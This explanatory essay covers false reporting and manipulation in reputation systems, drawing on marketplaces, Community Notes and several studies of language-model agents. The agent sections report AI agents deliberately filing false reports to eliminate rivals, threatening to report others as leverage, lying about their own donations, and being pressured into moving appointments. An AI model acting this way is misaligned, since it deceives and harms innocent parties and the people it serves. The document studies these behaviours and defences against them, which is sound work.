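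One of Buterin's remedies is to limit how quickly validators can leave, so that an attacker has to keep paying, as in the second row of the table, but this also traps the victims for longer. Another lets newcomers commit to joining only if enough others do, which makes it easier to resist an attacker together. The third row shows why replacements matter. Entry fees and poor treatment of newcomers protect a market against whitewashing, but they would also slow replacements and make discouragement attacks more profitable.

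If the marketplace passed the fine of 15 on to whoever complained, the attacker could profit even if the rival never left. *STAKESURE* (2024), a proposal for compensating victims out of confiscated deposits, destroys part of the money so that griefing always costs the attacker money.

### "I was framed"

Suppose a marketplace finds obviously fake praise on 100 listings, where 90 of the sellers bought it themselves and rivals bought it for the other ten. If the marketplace suspends all 100, it punishes ten innocent sellers and encourages more framing. If it spares anyone who claims to have been framed, all 100 will make that claim, and buying reviews becomes safe. It could spare only sellers whose fake reviews are too clumsy to be their own work, but guilty sellers would then buy clumsy reviews.

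Amazon seems to have tended to disbelieve sellers who said they had been framed. Longreads reports that pleading guilty was often the only way for suspended sellers to get their accounts back. This gave innocent sellers a reason to confess, and their confessions made it look as if framing hardly ever happened.

Google changed Penguin to ignore suspicious links rather than punish the site they benefit. This largely avoids the need to decide who is responsible, but it also weakens deterrence. Suppose a batch of fake reviews costs 1 and earns a seller 5 if the platform doesn't notice. A suspension would cost the seller 20 and be worth 8 to a competitor.

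| Policy | Share of fakes detected | Seller who buys for itself | Competitor who buys to frame the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the beneficiary | 50% | −8.5 | +3 |
| Ignore the reviews | 50% | +1.5 | −1 |
| Ignore the reviews | 90% | −0.5 | −1 |

Ignoring the reviews always makes framing a rival pointless, but it discourages sellers from buying reviews for themselves only if the platform detects more than 80% of them. A platform with weaker detection could ignore suspicious reviews automatically and suspend a seller only when it has evidence of who bought them, such as a payment or a message.

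Some evidence is too serious to ignore. A photo of a burning charger may come from a competitor, but the charger may also be dangerous. The marketplace could stop selling it while somebody tests another unit, and wait for the result before deciding whether to penalize the seller, though an innocent seller would still lose money during the pause.

The enforcer can often identify both parties to baiting, so it can treat the provocation as a violation too. After the 2006 World Cup final, FIFA suspended Zidane for three matches and Materazzi, who had provoked him, for two.

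If the enforcer can't find out who was at fault, it can split the penalty. Buterin's shared reduction does this for a whole network. In a dispute between two parties, the shop in the earlier example could deduct 5 each from the manager and the supplier for a missed delivery. Someone who causes disputes with 20 people then loses 100, while each victim loses 5. But a ring of 20 people can exploit this if each member starts one dispute with the same target, who then loses 100. Split penalties therefore work best when they are small and the enforcer checks whether the people in dispute with the target are connected.

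## False reports among language-model agents, and rules that limit them

Few students in Carpenter and colleagues' envelope contest lied as much as was in their interest, apparently because most people dislike lying. AI agents may not share this reluctance. Ye and Steinhardt tested this by letting language-model agents report one another while competing for rewards. In the simplest version, a single report removed its target for the rest of the run. Nobody checked whether the report was true, and a removed agent earned nothing more.

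### The simulations

Ye and Steinhardt built three environments, each with written rules, and ran them for 15 rounds.

In the advertising simulation, 16, 32 or 64 agents each promoted a product on the same platform. Every round, 64 simulated users voted for the post they liked best, and an agent's reward was its number of votes. The rules, taken from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims, among other things. The chatbot simulation also had 16, 32 or 64 agents, which met in pairs. Both agents in a pair answered the same request, five simulated users chose between the answers, and the winner earned a point. In the fishing simulation, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake whose stock could recover from moderate but not heavy fishing. Every agent could see what the others had caught.

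Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by *finetuning* (further training) Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. The good agents in these runs received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

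Other bad agents were created with prompts alone. One prompt told agents to win at all costs. Another added a hint that the enforcement mechanism could help eliminate competitors, and a third explicitly told agents to use the report tool to eliminate them.

Every agent saw a list of banned agents, but the list didn't show who had reported them or for what offence. Observers could learn almost nothing about the rules from it, so the experiment measures harm to innocent targets and doesn't test whether false reports lead observers to learn a wrong rule.

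### How the agents used reports

The finetuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones, even though their prompts told them to comply. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, a much larger share of their reports was also false, although nothing in their training concerned reporting. Any report led to removal, so compliant agents in both simulations disappeared nearly as fast as violators.

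Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if a separate language model, GPT-5-mini, had not flagged the target for a violation. Their count therefore includes honest mistakes. It probably also includes some accurate reports, since GPT-5-mini missed 20% to 24% of the agents that a stronger judge classified as violators.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that some of the false reports were deliberate. One advertiser planned to report another because their products competed, and wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Bad agents wrote such reasoning far more often than good ones. In the chatbot simulation, the prompts may have encouraged it, because they reminded agents to consider their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. But the good agents got the same reminder, and the advertisers got none.

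In the fishing simulation, the finetuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the fact that a rival who overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting real offenders. An advertiser, by contrast, gains votes from the removal of any rival, guilty or not. GPT-5-mini flagged about 55% of the agents in the sampled transcripts from both the fishing and the chatbot simulations, so a higher share of offenders in the lake doesn't explain the difference. Catches were also visible, which probably helped, whereas a chatbot saw only its own opponent's answer.

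Self-interest doesn't fully explain the accuracy, though. Removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the rest, so a purely selfish agent might report everybody. Agents prompted to win at all costs nearly did, and their reports eliminated most of the population within three rounds. In the other two simulations, the same prompt raised the rate of false reports only modestly. Prompted agents there roughly matched the finetuned agents' rate only when they also got the hint about eliminating competitors.

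The main results held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the finetuning with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Doubling the training examples from 10,000 to 20,000 increased false reports by the bad agents and accurate reports by the good ones.

Agents filed false reports at about the same rate in groups of 16, 32 and 64, with no significant difference. The prediction that sellers in large markets lie less, because they share the gain with more rivals, matters only if lying has a downside. Here every report succeeded, agents gave up nothing to file one, and nobody punished liars, so even a 63rd of a rival's votes made a report worthwhile. Ye and Steinhardt similarly suggest that abuse may be worthwhile whenever it is available, but they also consider it possible that current models can't adjust their strategy to the level of competition. Varying the group size under a rule that punishes liars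 would be a better test of the prediction.

### Threats to report

A few bad agents also used private messages against their rivals. Some advertisers tried to recruit others to report a third agent, and some fishers threatened to report competitors as leverage. Some chatbots sent opponents misleading instructions to try to get a weaker or rule-breaking answer. If someone reported that answer, the sanction would be a provoked one.

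Such messages were rare, and Ye and Steinhardt did not measure how often they worked. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a threat directly in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*. One AI agent managed a professor's calendar, and a student's agent wanted a time that was already taken. The student's agent threatened to report the professor to the department for discrimination unless the professor's agent gave up the existing commitment. In some runs, the student's agent applied softer pressure by asking for an accommodation instead.

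The pressure worked in 30% of runs when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and the professor's agent then moved or double-booked the earlier commitment. When the agents included Claude Opus 4.8, it worked in 10% of runs, and the professor's agent only shortened the professor's attendance. Part of this difference may come from the attack prompts, which Chugh and colleagues had refined on GPT-5.4.

Since a successful threat never leads to a report, a system that judges agents by their reports has nothing to judge.

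### Checking reports and removing reporters

Ye and Steinhardt next kept removal as the penalty but changed the conditions for it. Their first improvement, *Checked*, sends every report to a verifier, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier receives the rules, the reporter's reason and the target's actions over the last three rounds, then outputs 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1 leads to removal. Ye and Steinhardt chose a small model because running a large one on every report would be too expensive.

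Under this rule, a liar loses nothing by repeating a false report. Suppose the verifier has an independent 10% chance of confirming each false report. A liar who reports the same innocent agent once a round for 15 rounds then has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of getting that agent removed.

Under *Backfire*, the verifier still checks every report, but a rejected report gets the reporter removed. The liar in this example has one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. In the payoff condition, the penalty L rises from zero to everything the reporter could still have earned.

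Honest reporters face the same penalty. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports because either the agent or the verifier is mistaken, an agent that files 15 reports has a 54% chance of removal. The risk rises with each report, so it is highest for the most conscientious reporters.

### Scoring reporters by their record

The remaining rules give each reporter a reliability score. If the verifier has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its score under *RepVote* is

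ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, which gives every newcomer a score of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and a false one.

Each report adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total. Once the total reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target, the contributing reporters' scores change according to the result, and the total returns to zero. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a score of 0.3 must report the target three times or find others who will report it. Only the verifier can get a target removed, so a bad score makes it harder for a reporter to trigger a check but never gets the reporter removed.

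The weakness of RepVote is that a liar can maintain a good score by also filing true reports. Two valid reports for every false one keep the score at 2/3 or above indefinitely. One remedy is to make each false report count k times:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k·f)

This raises the price of a lie but leaves it constant, so a liar who pays it can continue forever. *EscRepVote* makes each false report more expensive than the one before. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on:

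ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k·(1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose k is 3 and an agent has filed four valid and four false reports. The numerator is 6 under all three formulas. The denominator is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 under RepVote, 3 + 4 + 12 = 19 with the constant multiplier and 3 + 4 + 30 = 37 under EscRepVote. The scores are 0.55, 0.32 and 0.16.

The table's third column gives the most false reports that an agent can include among 300 reports without its score falling below 2/3, if it files the valid ones first. The last two columns cover the earlier example of the liar who reports one innocent agent every round for 15 rounds, with a verifier that wrongly confirms one false report in ten.

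| Rule | Score after four valid and four false reports | False reports possible among 300 | Checks the liar can obtain | Chance of removing the innocent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | no score | no limit | 15 | 79% |
| Backfire | no score | none, if the verifier catches them | 1 | 10% |
| RepVote | 0.55 | 100 | 6 | 47% |
| Constant multiplier | 0.32 | 42 | 5 | 41% |
| EscRepVote | 0.16 | 9 | 4 | 34% |

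EscRepVote limits occasional liars far more than the other two formulas do. It has only a modest advantage against a liar who never files a valid report, because even RepVote quickly lowers that agent's score.

### How the rules performed

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules in the simulations by measuring how quickly each one removed violators and compliant agents. They summarised the result in a number that equals 1 if removals are random. If a rule removes both kinds of agent at steady rates, this number is the violators' rate divided by the compliant agents' rate, so 3 means that violators are removed three times as fast. An agent counts as a violator if GPT-5-mini flagged it at any point in the run, whether Ye and Steinhardt had designed it to be good or bad. In the table, *naive* is the original rule, which removes any agent that is reported.

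| Simulation | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
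| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

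Even a small verifier helped in almost every setting. The Checked rule did best when prompted agents in the advertising and chatbot simulations were told only to win. It did little when bad agents had instructions to abuse reports, presumably because they could keep trying until the verifier made a mistake.

Backfire performed best in five of the six settings where prompts hinted at abuse or demanded it. Agents that lie often soon file a report that the verifier rejects, and in these simulations they usually break the other rules too, so removing them also removes violators. Backfire would work less well in a market where some false reporters otherwise behave well. With finetuned chatbots it did worse than random removal, at 0.72, because it also removed good agents for occasional inaccurate reports.

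EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of attacker to expect. Its main weakness is that it never removes an agent for lying. A liar stays until somebody else reports it for a violation, which is why EscRepVote scored 1.83 against chatbots told to abuse reports, while Backfire scored 6.83. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings, but 71% more against advertisers given the same instructions.

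Small differences in the table may be noise, because each figure is an average of only eight runs. In a test of different values of k with four runs per configuration, EscRepVote's result for chatbots told to win was 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 for k of 1, 3, 5 and 7. There is no obvious reason why a stricter penalty should help, then hurt, then help again. Ye and Steinhardt kept k at 3, which was best in six of nine settings.

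### Longer records and new identities

Two problems with EscRepVote could not appear in 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt did not test either, but both follow from the formula.

The escalating penalty eventually gives honest agents low scores. Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports. After 100 reports, the agent's score is 0.68, about the same as a newcomer's. It falls to 0.54 after 200 reports, 0.33 after 500 and 0.20 after 1,000, although the agent's accuracy has not changed. The number of rejected reports grows in proportion to the total number of reports, but the penalty grows roughly with the square of that total. RepVote would give the same agent a score of 0.95, and the constant multiplier would give it 0.86.

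Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, any agent that files a fixed share of false reports ends up with a score near zero. They present this as a way to stop liars from hiding behind true reports, but the proof also applies to honest mistakes. After 1,000 reports, the honest agent would have to report a violator four times to get a check that a newcomer gets with one report. Counting only each agent's last 100 reports would keep the honest agent's score near 0.68, but it would also let a liar file about five false reports in every hundred indefinitely.

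The other problem is whitewashing, in which an agent takes a new identity to restore its score to the starting value of 2/3. The simulations did not allow this. If agents could create identities at will, the liar in the earlier example could use a new one for every report and again obtain 15 checks, with the same 79% chance of success as under Checked. Even the honest agent with a score of 0.20 would have a reason to abandon its name, and doing so would erase the best evidence of its accuracy.

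Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis also covers only a single reporter who lies at a steady rate. They note that attackers who coordinate or adapt to their current score might defeat a rule that works against steady liars. An attacker could also target the verifier, for instance by writing reasons that mislead it.

### When agents judge gossip for themselves

Agents can also punish one another without a central rule, by refusing to help anyone with a bad reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this with a framework called ALIGN, in which agents publish messages about one another and each reader decides what to believe.

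The main test was a donation game with nine agents and 36 rounds. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that another received 5. The recipient then published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read all the messages and also remembered their own encounters. Each pair met only once, so donors could not expect the recipient to repay them and could only hope that a good reputation would make others generous.

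The prompts told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff and said that the game would continue indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues show that generosity can be rational under these conditions if agents value a point next round at 1/5 of a point now or more, where 1/5 is the ratio of a donation's cost to its benefit. They set the value of a next-round point at 0.99. Six of the eight models tested never donated without gossip, but donation rates with gossip ranged from 60% to 100%.

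Zhu and colleagues then introduced two colluders that never donated, falsely praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues say that capable agents compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and donated less to the colluders. The comparison of earnings doesn't show how much the false criticism reduced its targets' earnings.

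The colluders may also have had little opportunity to lie. In the standard game, each agent receives four times and writes a message each time, for a total of 36 messages. If the collusion test kept this schedule, the two colluders wrote eight messages. They met only once, so only one of those messages could praise the other colluder. The colluders refused regular agents seven times, and each refusal let a regular agent publish a truthful complaint. These complaints could come from four to seven different agents, depending on how many agents both colluders refused.

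Some agents published false messages without being instructed to. In one game, an agent running on Qwen3-235B received a donation but announced that the donor had refused, and advised others to withhold their help. In another, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor who had given nothing.

Zhu and colleagues also varied what agents could publish. In one version, donors could describe their own behaviour, truthfully or not, alongside the recipient's message. In two others, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning in one version and with 1 defined as approval in the other. The table gives the share of rounds in which donors gave.

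| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and donors' own claims | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% |
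| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 26% | 47% |

When donors reported their own behaviour, cooperation nearly collapsed among agents running on three of the models. Agents running on Llama 4 Maverick reported truthfully in only 15% of rounds, those on Qwen3-235B in 36% and those on Kimi K2 in 49%. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that in the first round it could keep its point and claim to have donated, because nobody yet had a track record to compare with the claim. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini almost always told the truth and kept donating. Each condition had only five runs, so the figures for the less consistent models are rough.

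The last two columns apply to public sanction records that store only a 1 or a 0, like the one Vinitsky and colleagues describe. Such a record can support cooperation among the more capable models, but o4-mini needed to know what the numbers meant. Even when the numbers had an agreed meaning, they worked less well than written messages for four of the eight models.

### Why gossip did less damage than reports

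Agents in ALIGN knew some facts firsthand, so liars could not mislead them about those facts. An agent that had donated knew that a message accusing it of refusing was false, which gave it a reason to distrust everything else the accuser wrote. An agent that had received nothing from a colluder had a similar reason to distrust praise of that colluder. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents never learned who had reported whom, and under the Naive rule such knowledge would have made no difference.

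In one of the scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues, an agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. The lie succeeded in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4, and in at most 30% of runs when one used Claude Opus 4.8. Some agents changed the calendar even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation. They had no earlier dealings to compare the claim with, and apparently took the other agent's word for it.

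The models in this experiment refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false information when their owner presented it as fact, so training agents to be honest doesn't prevent owners from spreading false information through them. Such a report would still lower the agent's reliability score, which is reasonable if the same owner keeps supplying the lies.

The penalties also differ. A donor who believes a false accusation withholds 5 points once, and the next donor can decide differently. Under Ye and Steinhardt's rules, one wrong decision takes away all the target's remaining rewards. When agents decide individually whom to exclude, a lie has less effect at first and contrary evidence has time to appear, but a real cheat also has time to find more victims.

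Liars in the donation game also had less to gain. When donors stop helping a falsely accused agent, the points they withhold don't go to the accuser, whereas an advertiser can win a banned rival's votes. The colluders were also a small minority, while half of Ye and Steinhardt's agents were bad. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most. A useful experiment would put ALIGN's messages into the advertising simulation, with the same share of bad agents.

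### Norms after a disruption

Bad agents can also weaken a norm by example, without accusing anyone. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 language-model agents play a game in groups of four, in which each agent could contribute up to 10 tokens to a shared fund. After 10 or 20 rounds, the researchers replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers whose prompts described a much lower contribution as normal.

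Contributions fell at once, then began to recover. The gap between the newcomers and the others almost disappeared within five rounds when the newcomers arrived after 20 rounds, but some of it remained when they arrived after 10. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a more established norm is more resilient. This fits the Classifier Norm Model, where the rules are easiest to influence early on. But the newcomers were also told in their prompts that they might adjust to the group, which a determined attacker would not do.

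Agents in this game rated one another after each round, and low ratings made it harder to get into good groups. Fewer than 1% of agents had ratings low enough to lose their place altogether. The ratings had only a small effect on how much low contributors gave in the next round. Letting the group talk before contributing had a much larger effect, and groups that could talk also recovered better after the newcomers joined.

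## Changing what is public and how reports are combined

Reliability scores restrain reporters with a bad record, but a platform often has no record to use. It can still combine reports so that a few extreme ones have little influence.

### Medians and trimmed means

If an agent has 20 ratings of 95 out of 100, two added zeros are enough to bring its plain mean below 90. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. A median goes further and keeps only the middle.

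| Rule | Zeros needed to bring the score below 90 | Score of a seller who cheats one customer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 85.5 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 4 | 95 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% off each end | 7 | 95 |
| Median | 20 | 95 |

The last column shows a seller with 100 customers, 90 of whom give a score of 95 while the ten victims give 0. Under the rules that resist the attacker, the victims' reports also have little or no effect on the seller's score. Medians suit questions on which honest people mostly agree, such as how fast a service usually responds, but they are poor at recording rare, serious offences because most of an offender's customers have nothing to report.

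An attacker who supplies fewer than half of the ratings can't push the median outside the range of the honest ratings, but can still move it within that range. For example, if the honest ratings are five threes, six fours and nine fives, adding eleven ones lowers the median from 4 to 3.

No formula that uses only the ratings can cope with a lying majority. If 20 people give an agent 95 and 21 give it 0, the zeros may come from an attacker, or the 95s may come from the agent's friends. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the formula must produce the same score.

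Limiting each reporter to one rating per target stops a single account from supplying that majority. But *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* points out that such limits work only if identities take money or effort to create, and a sanction ring of real people doesn't need fake identities.

### Agreement across divides

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, a contributor writes a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other contributors rate the note. X displays it under the post if it gets enough support from raters who usually disagree with each other. The note is a report against the post, and displaying it is a public sanction.

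X publishes the core formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint f_u and the note's viewpoint f_n are positions on a single scale, which usually resembles the political left and right. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, is the support that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains.

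The calculation has three steps:

1. Each rating becomes a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful".
2. A program searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the program attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can.
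3. X displays the note if i_n is above 0.40 and the note passes some further checks.

Suppose 70 people of average leniency, roughly the usual number of raters, rate a note. They belong to two camps with viewpoints of −0.4 and +0.4. With those values fixed, the formula gives these scores:

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Helpfulness score | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 from one camp, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.34 | No |
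| 60 "helpful" from one camp, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 86% | 0.20 | No |
| 35 "helpful" from one camp, 35 "not helpful" from the other | 50% | 0.14 | No |
| 35 from each camp, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.57 | Yes |

A large majority from one camp is therefore not enough. But X's formula estimates an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so one actor can run accounts that appear to belong to opposite camps and have them give a target the same rating. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming Consensus*, using simulations with X's published data. Of the notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% could cross the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The share was up to 31.6% among all notes below the threshold, but zero among those that the formula classed as "not helpful". Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly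 all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. With the raters' values fixed, the program in effect fits a straight line to a graph of ratings against viewpoints, and the note's score is the line's height at the neutral viewpoint. If nearly all raters are on one side of neutral, a "not helpful" rating from someone even further out on that side can tilt the line and raise its height at neutral.

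X has since added a second calculation that uses only ratings it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked a random 1% of contributors, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. As described, this check can only keep notes from appearing, so it doesn't help a good note that coordinated raters have voted down.

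The figures in *Gaming Consensus* cover only the core formula, not X's other safeguards, such as its search for accounts that repeatedly vote together. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X, which had an interest in a reassuring result. That makes the unflattering figures more credible, but nobody outside X seems to have tested how well the new filter works.

### Voting down accurate notes

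Blocking a good note is easier than promoting a bad one, because the attackers don't have to imitate agreement. In the last row of the table, the note fails if just 14 of the 70 raters switch to "not helpful", whichever camp they are in.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes from one side only. When they made up about 20% of all raters, none of the helpful notes from that side appeared, and notes from the other side were unaffected. Blocking 90% of the targeted notes took 5% to 19% of the raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mainly rated notes from their own side.

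When bad raters marked down helpful notes from both sides, about 12% of the population was enough to block every helpful note, even without coordination. X's code excludes raters who match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This filter caught most of the bad raters when they made up less than 12% of the population, but above that they shifted the verdicts so far that their ratings matched often enough to pass. This result comes from a single run at each setting, whereas the figures for coordinated raters are averages over 100 runs.

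X had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so 20% would be about 230,000 accounts. Nobody is likely to assemble that many in secret. But to manipulate a single note, an attacker needs only a large enough share of the people who rate it, which could be a few dozen accounts or fewer.

Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. Chuai and colleagues found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes (30.2%) later disappeared because their scores fell. Ratings increased by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and people whose past ratings conflicted with the note writer's became more negative. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers removed the opponents' ratings and reran the algorithm, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

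However, removing a note's harshest critics is bound to raise its score, and the formula is supposed to give weight to opponents' ratings. Chuai and colleagues think inaccurate notes probably don't explain most of the disappearances, because earlier studies found that displayed notes were generally accurate. But they can't tell whether the opponents were coordinating or were sincere partisans who noticed the note at the same time.

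### Requiring a purchase

A platform can also make false reports more expensive. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared two travel sites to estimate how much this matters. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore required paying for a room and left a credit card record.

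Mayzlin and colleagues looked for signs of fake reviews across 2,931 hotels in US cities, without trying to identify individual fakes. They measured how much worse each hotel's reviews were on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, then checked whether the gap was larger for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre. A hotel that deserved bad reviews should get them on both sites, and a general difference between the sites' users should affect isolated hotels too.

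They estimate that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had six more fake negative reviews on TripAdvisor than an isolated hotel. That is substantial, since the average hotel had 30 one- or two-star reviews there. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

The size of the owner matters because a fake review helps only one hotel, but if a company with 41 hotels gets caught, all 41 may suffer. This fits the payoff condition for false reports, in which a higher L deters lying. The estimates assume that users of the two sites react the same way to, say, a crowded hotel district.

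Requiring a purchase also excludes some honest reports. A guest who booked by phone could not warn anyone on Expedia about a dirty room. The hotels averaged 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on TripAdvisor, though much of that gap is probably due to TripAdvisor's popularity as a review site.

The protection also weakens as the price of the purchase falls. It works for hotel rooms but much less well for AI agents that charge a cent. A receipt proves only that the reporter was a customer, not that the complaint is true. The ERC-8004 standard includes plans for a separate registry of independent checks on an agent's work, such as repeating the task, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains they studied.

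### Deposits

A deposit that the reporter loses if the report is rejected works even where there is nothing to buy, but it is hard to set an amount that deters liars and not victims. Suppose the deposit is 50. A rival who would gain 200 from a seller's expulsion and has a 30% chance of success can expect to win 60 and lose 35, so it files. A cheated customer who values the penalty at 15 and has an 80% chance of success can expect to gain 12 and lose 10, so filing is barely worthwhile.

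The customer gains 2 on average by complaining, but someone with savings of 60 would have to risk most of them, and someone with savings of 40 can't file at all. Raising the deposit makes this worse. The deposit must be 86 to deter the rival, and at that level even a wealthy customer would expect to lose money by complaining.

Deposits deter poor honest reporters more than rich dishonest ones. A platform could waive them for people who can't afford them, but an attacker's fake accounts would all look poor. It could instead accept reputation as the deposit, but that would favour established members over newcomers. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow takes one reputation point from users who vote down an answer, though this is a fee rather than a deposit because they don't get the point back if they were right.

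Any deposit also requires someone to decide whether the report was true. When the evidence is missing, the platform has to keep honest reporters' deposits, return liars' deposits, or hold all of them indefinitely.

### Paying for truth without checking it

If nobody can check the facts, a platform might reward reporters who agree with everyone else. Community Notes did something similar in September 2022, when it began scoring contributors by whether their ratings matched the final verdict on each note. Contributors needed a high enough score to write their own notes.

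Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority raters were adapting to the expected verdict.

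This is hard to prove because Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and much else changed on the site. But the incentive is clear enough, since someone who expects to be outvoted loses influence by being honest.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority. This would protect honest dissenters, but it might also protect a ring of raters who always vote the same way, since their ratings would be very predictable.

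The *peer-prediction method*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays reporters for how well their reports predict what someone else will report. Suppose a quarter of a town's kitchens are dirty. A diner notices the dirt on 40% of visits to a dirty kitchen and never sees any in a clean one. A diner who has seen dirt knows that the next diner has a 40% chance of seeing it too, while a diner who has seen none would put that chance at about 7%.

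If the platform paid for agreement, a diner who had seen dirt would do better to deny it, because the next diner will probably see nothing. Under peer prediction, the platform instead converts each report into a forecast, 40% or 7%, and pays more the closer the forecast comes to what the next diner reports. With a standard formula that pays up to 100 cents, the payments are:

| Report | Next diner reports dirt | Next diner reports no dirt |
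|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 64 | 84 |
| No dirt | 13 | 100 |

A diner who saw dirt expects 76 cents for reporting it (0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 84) and 65 cents for denying it. A diner who saw none expects 94 cents for saying so and 83 cents for falsely reporting dirt. Each diner therefore expects to earn the most by telling the truth, as long as the others do too.

That last condition is the weakness, because if all the diners agree never to mention dirt, each earns almost 100 cents, more than the average of 92 they earn by reporting honestly. Diners who agree to report dirt everywhere earn only 64 cents each, but a rival restaurant could easily pay them the difference.

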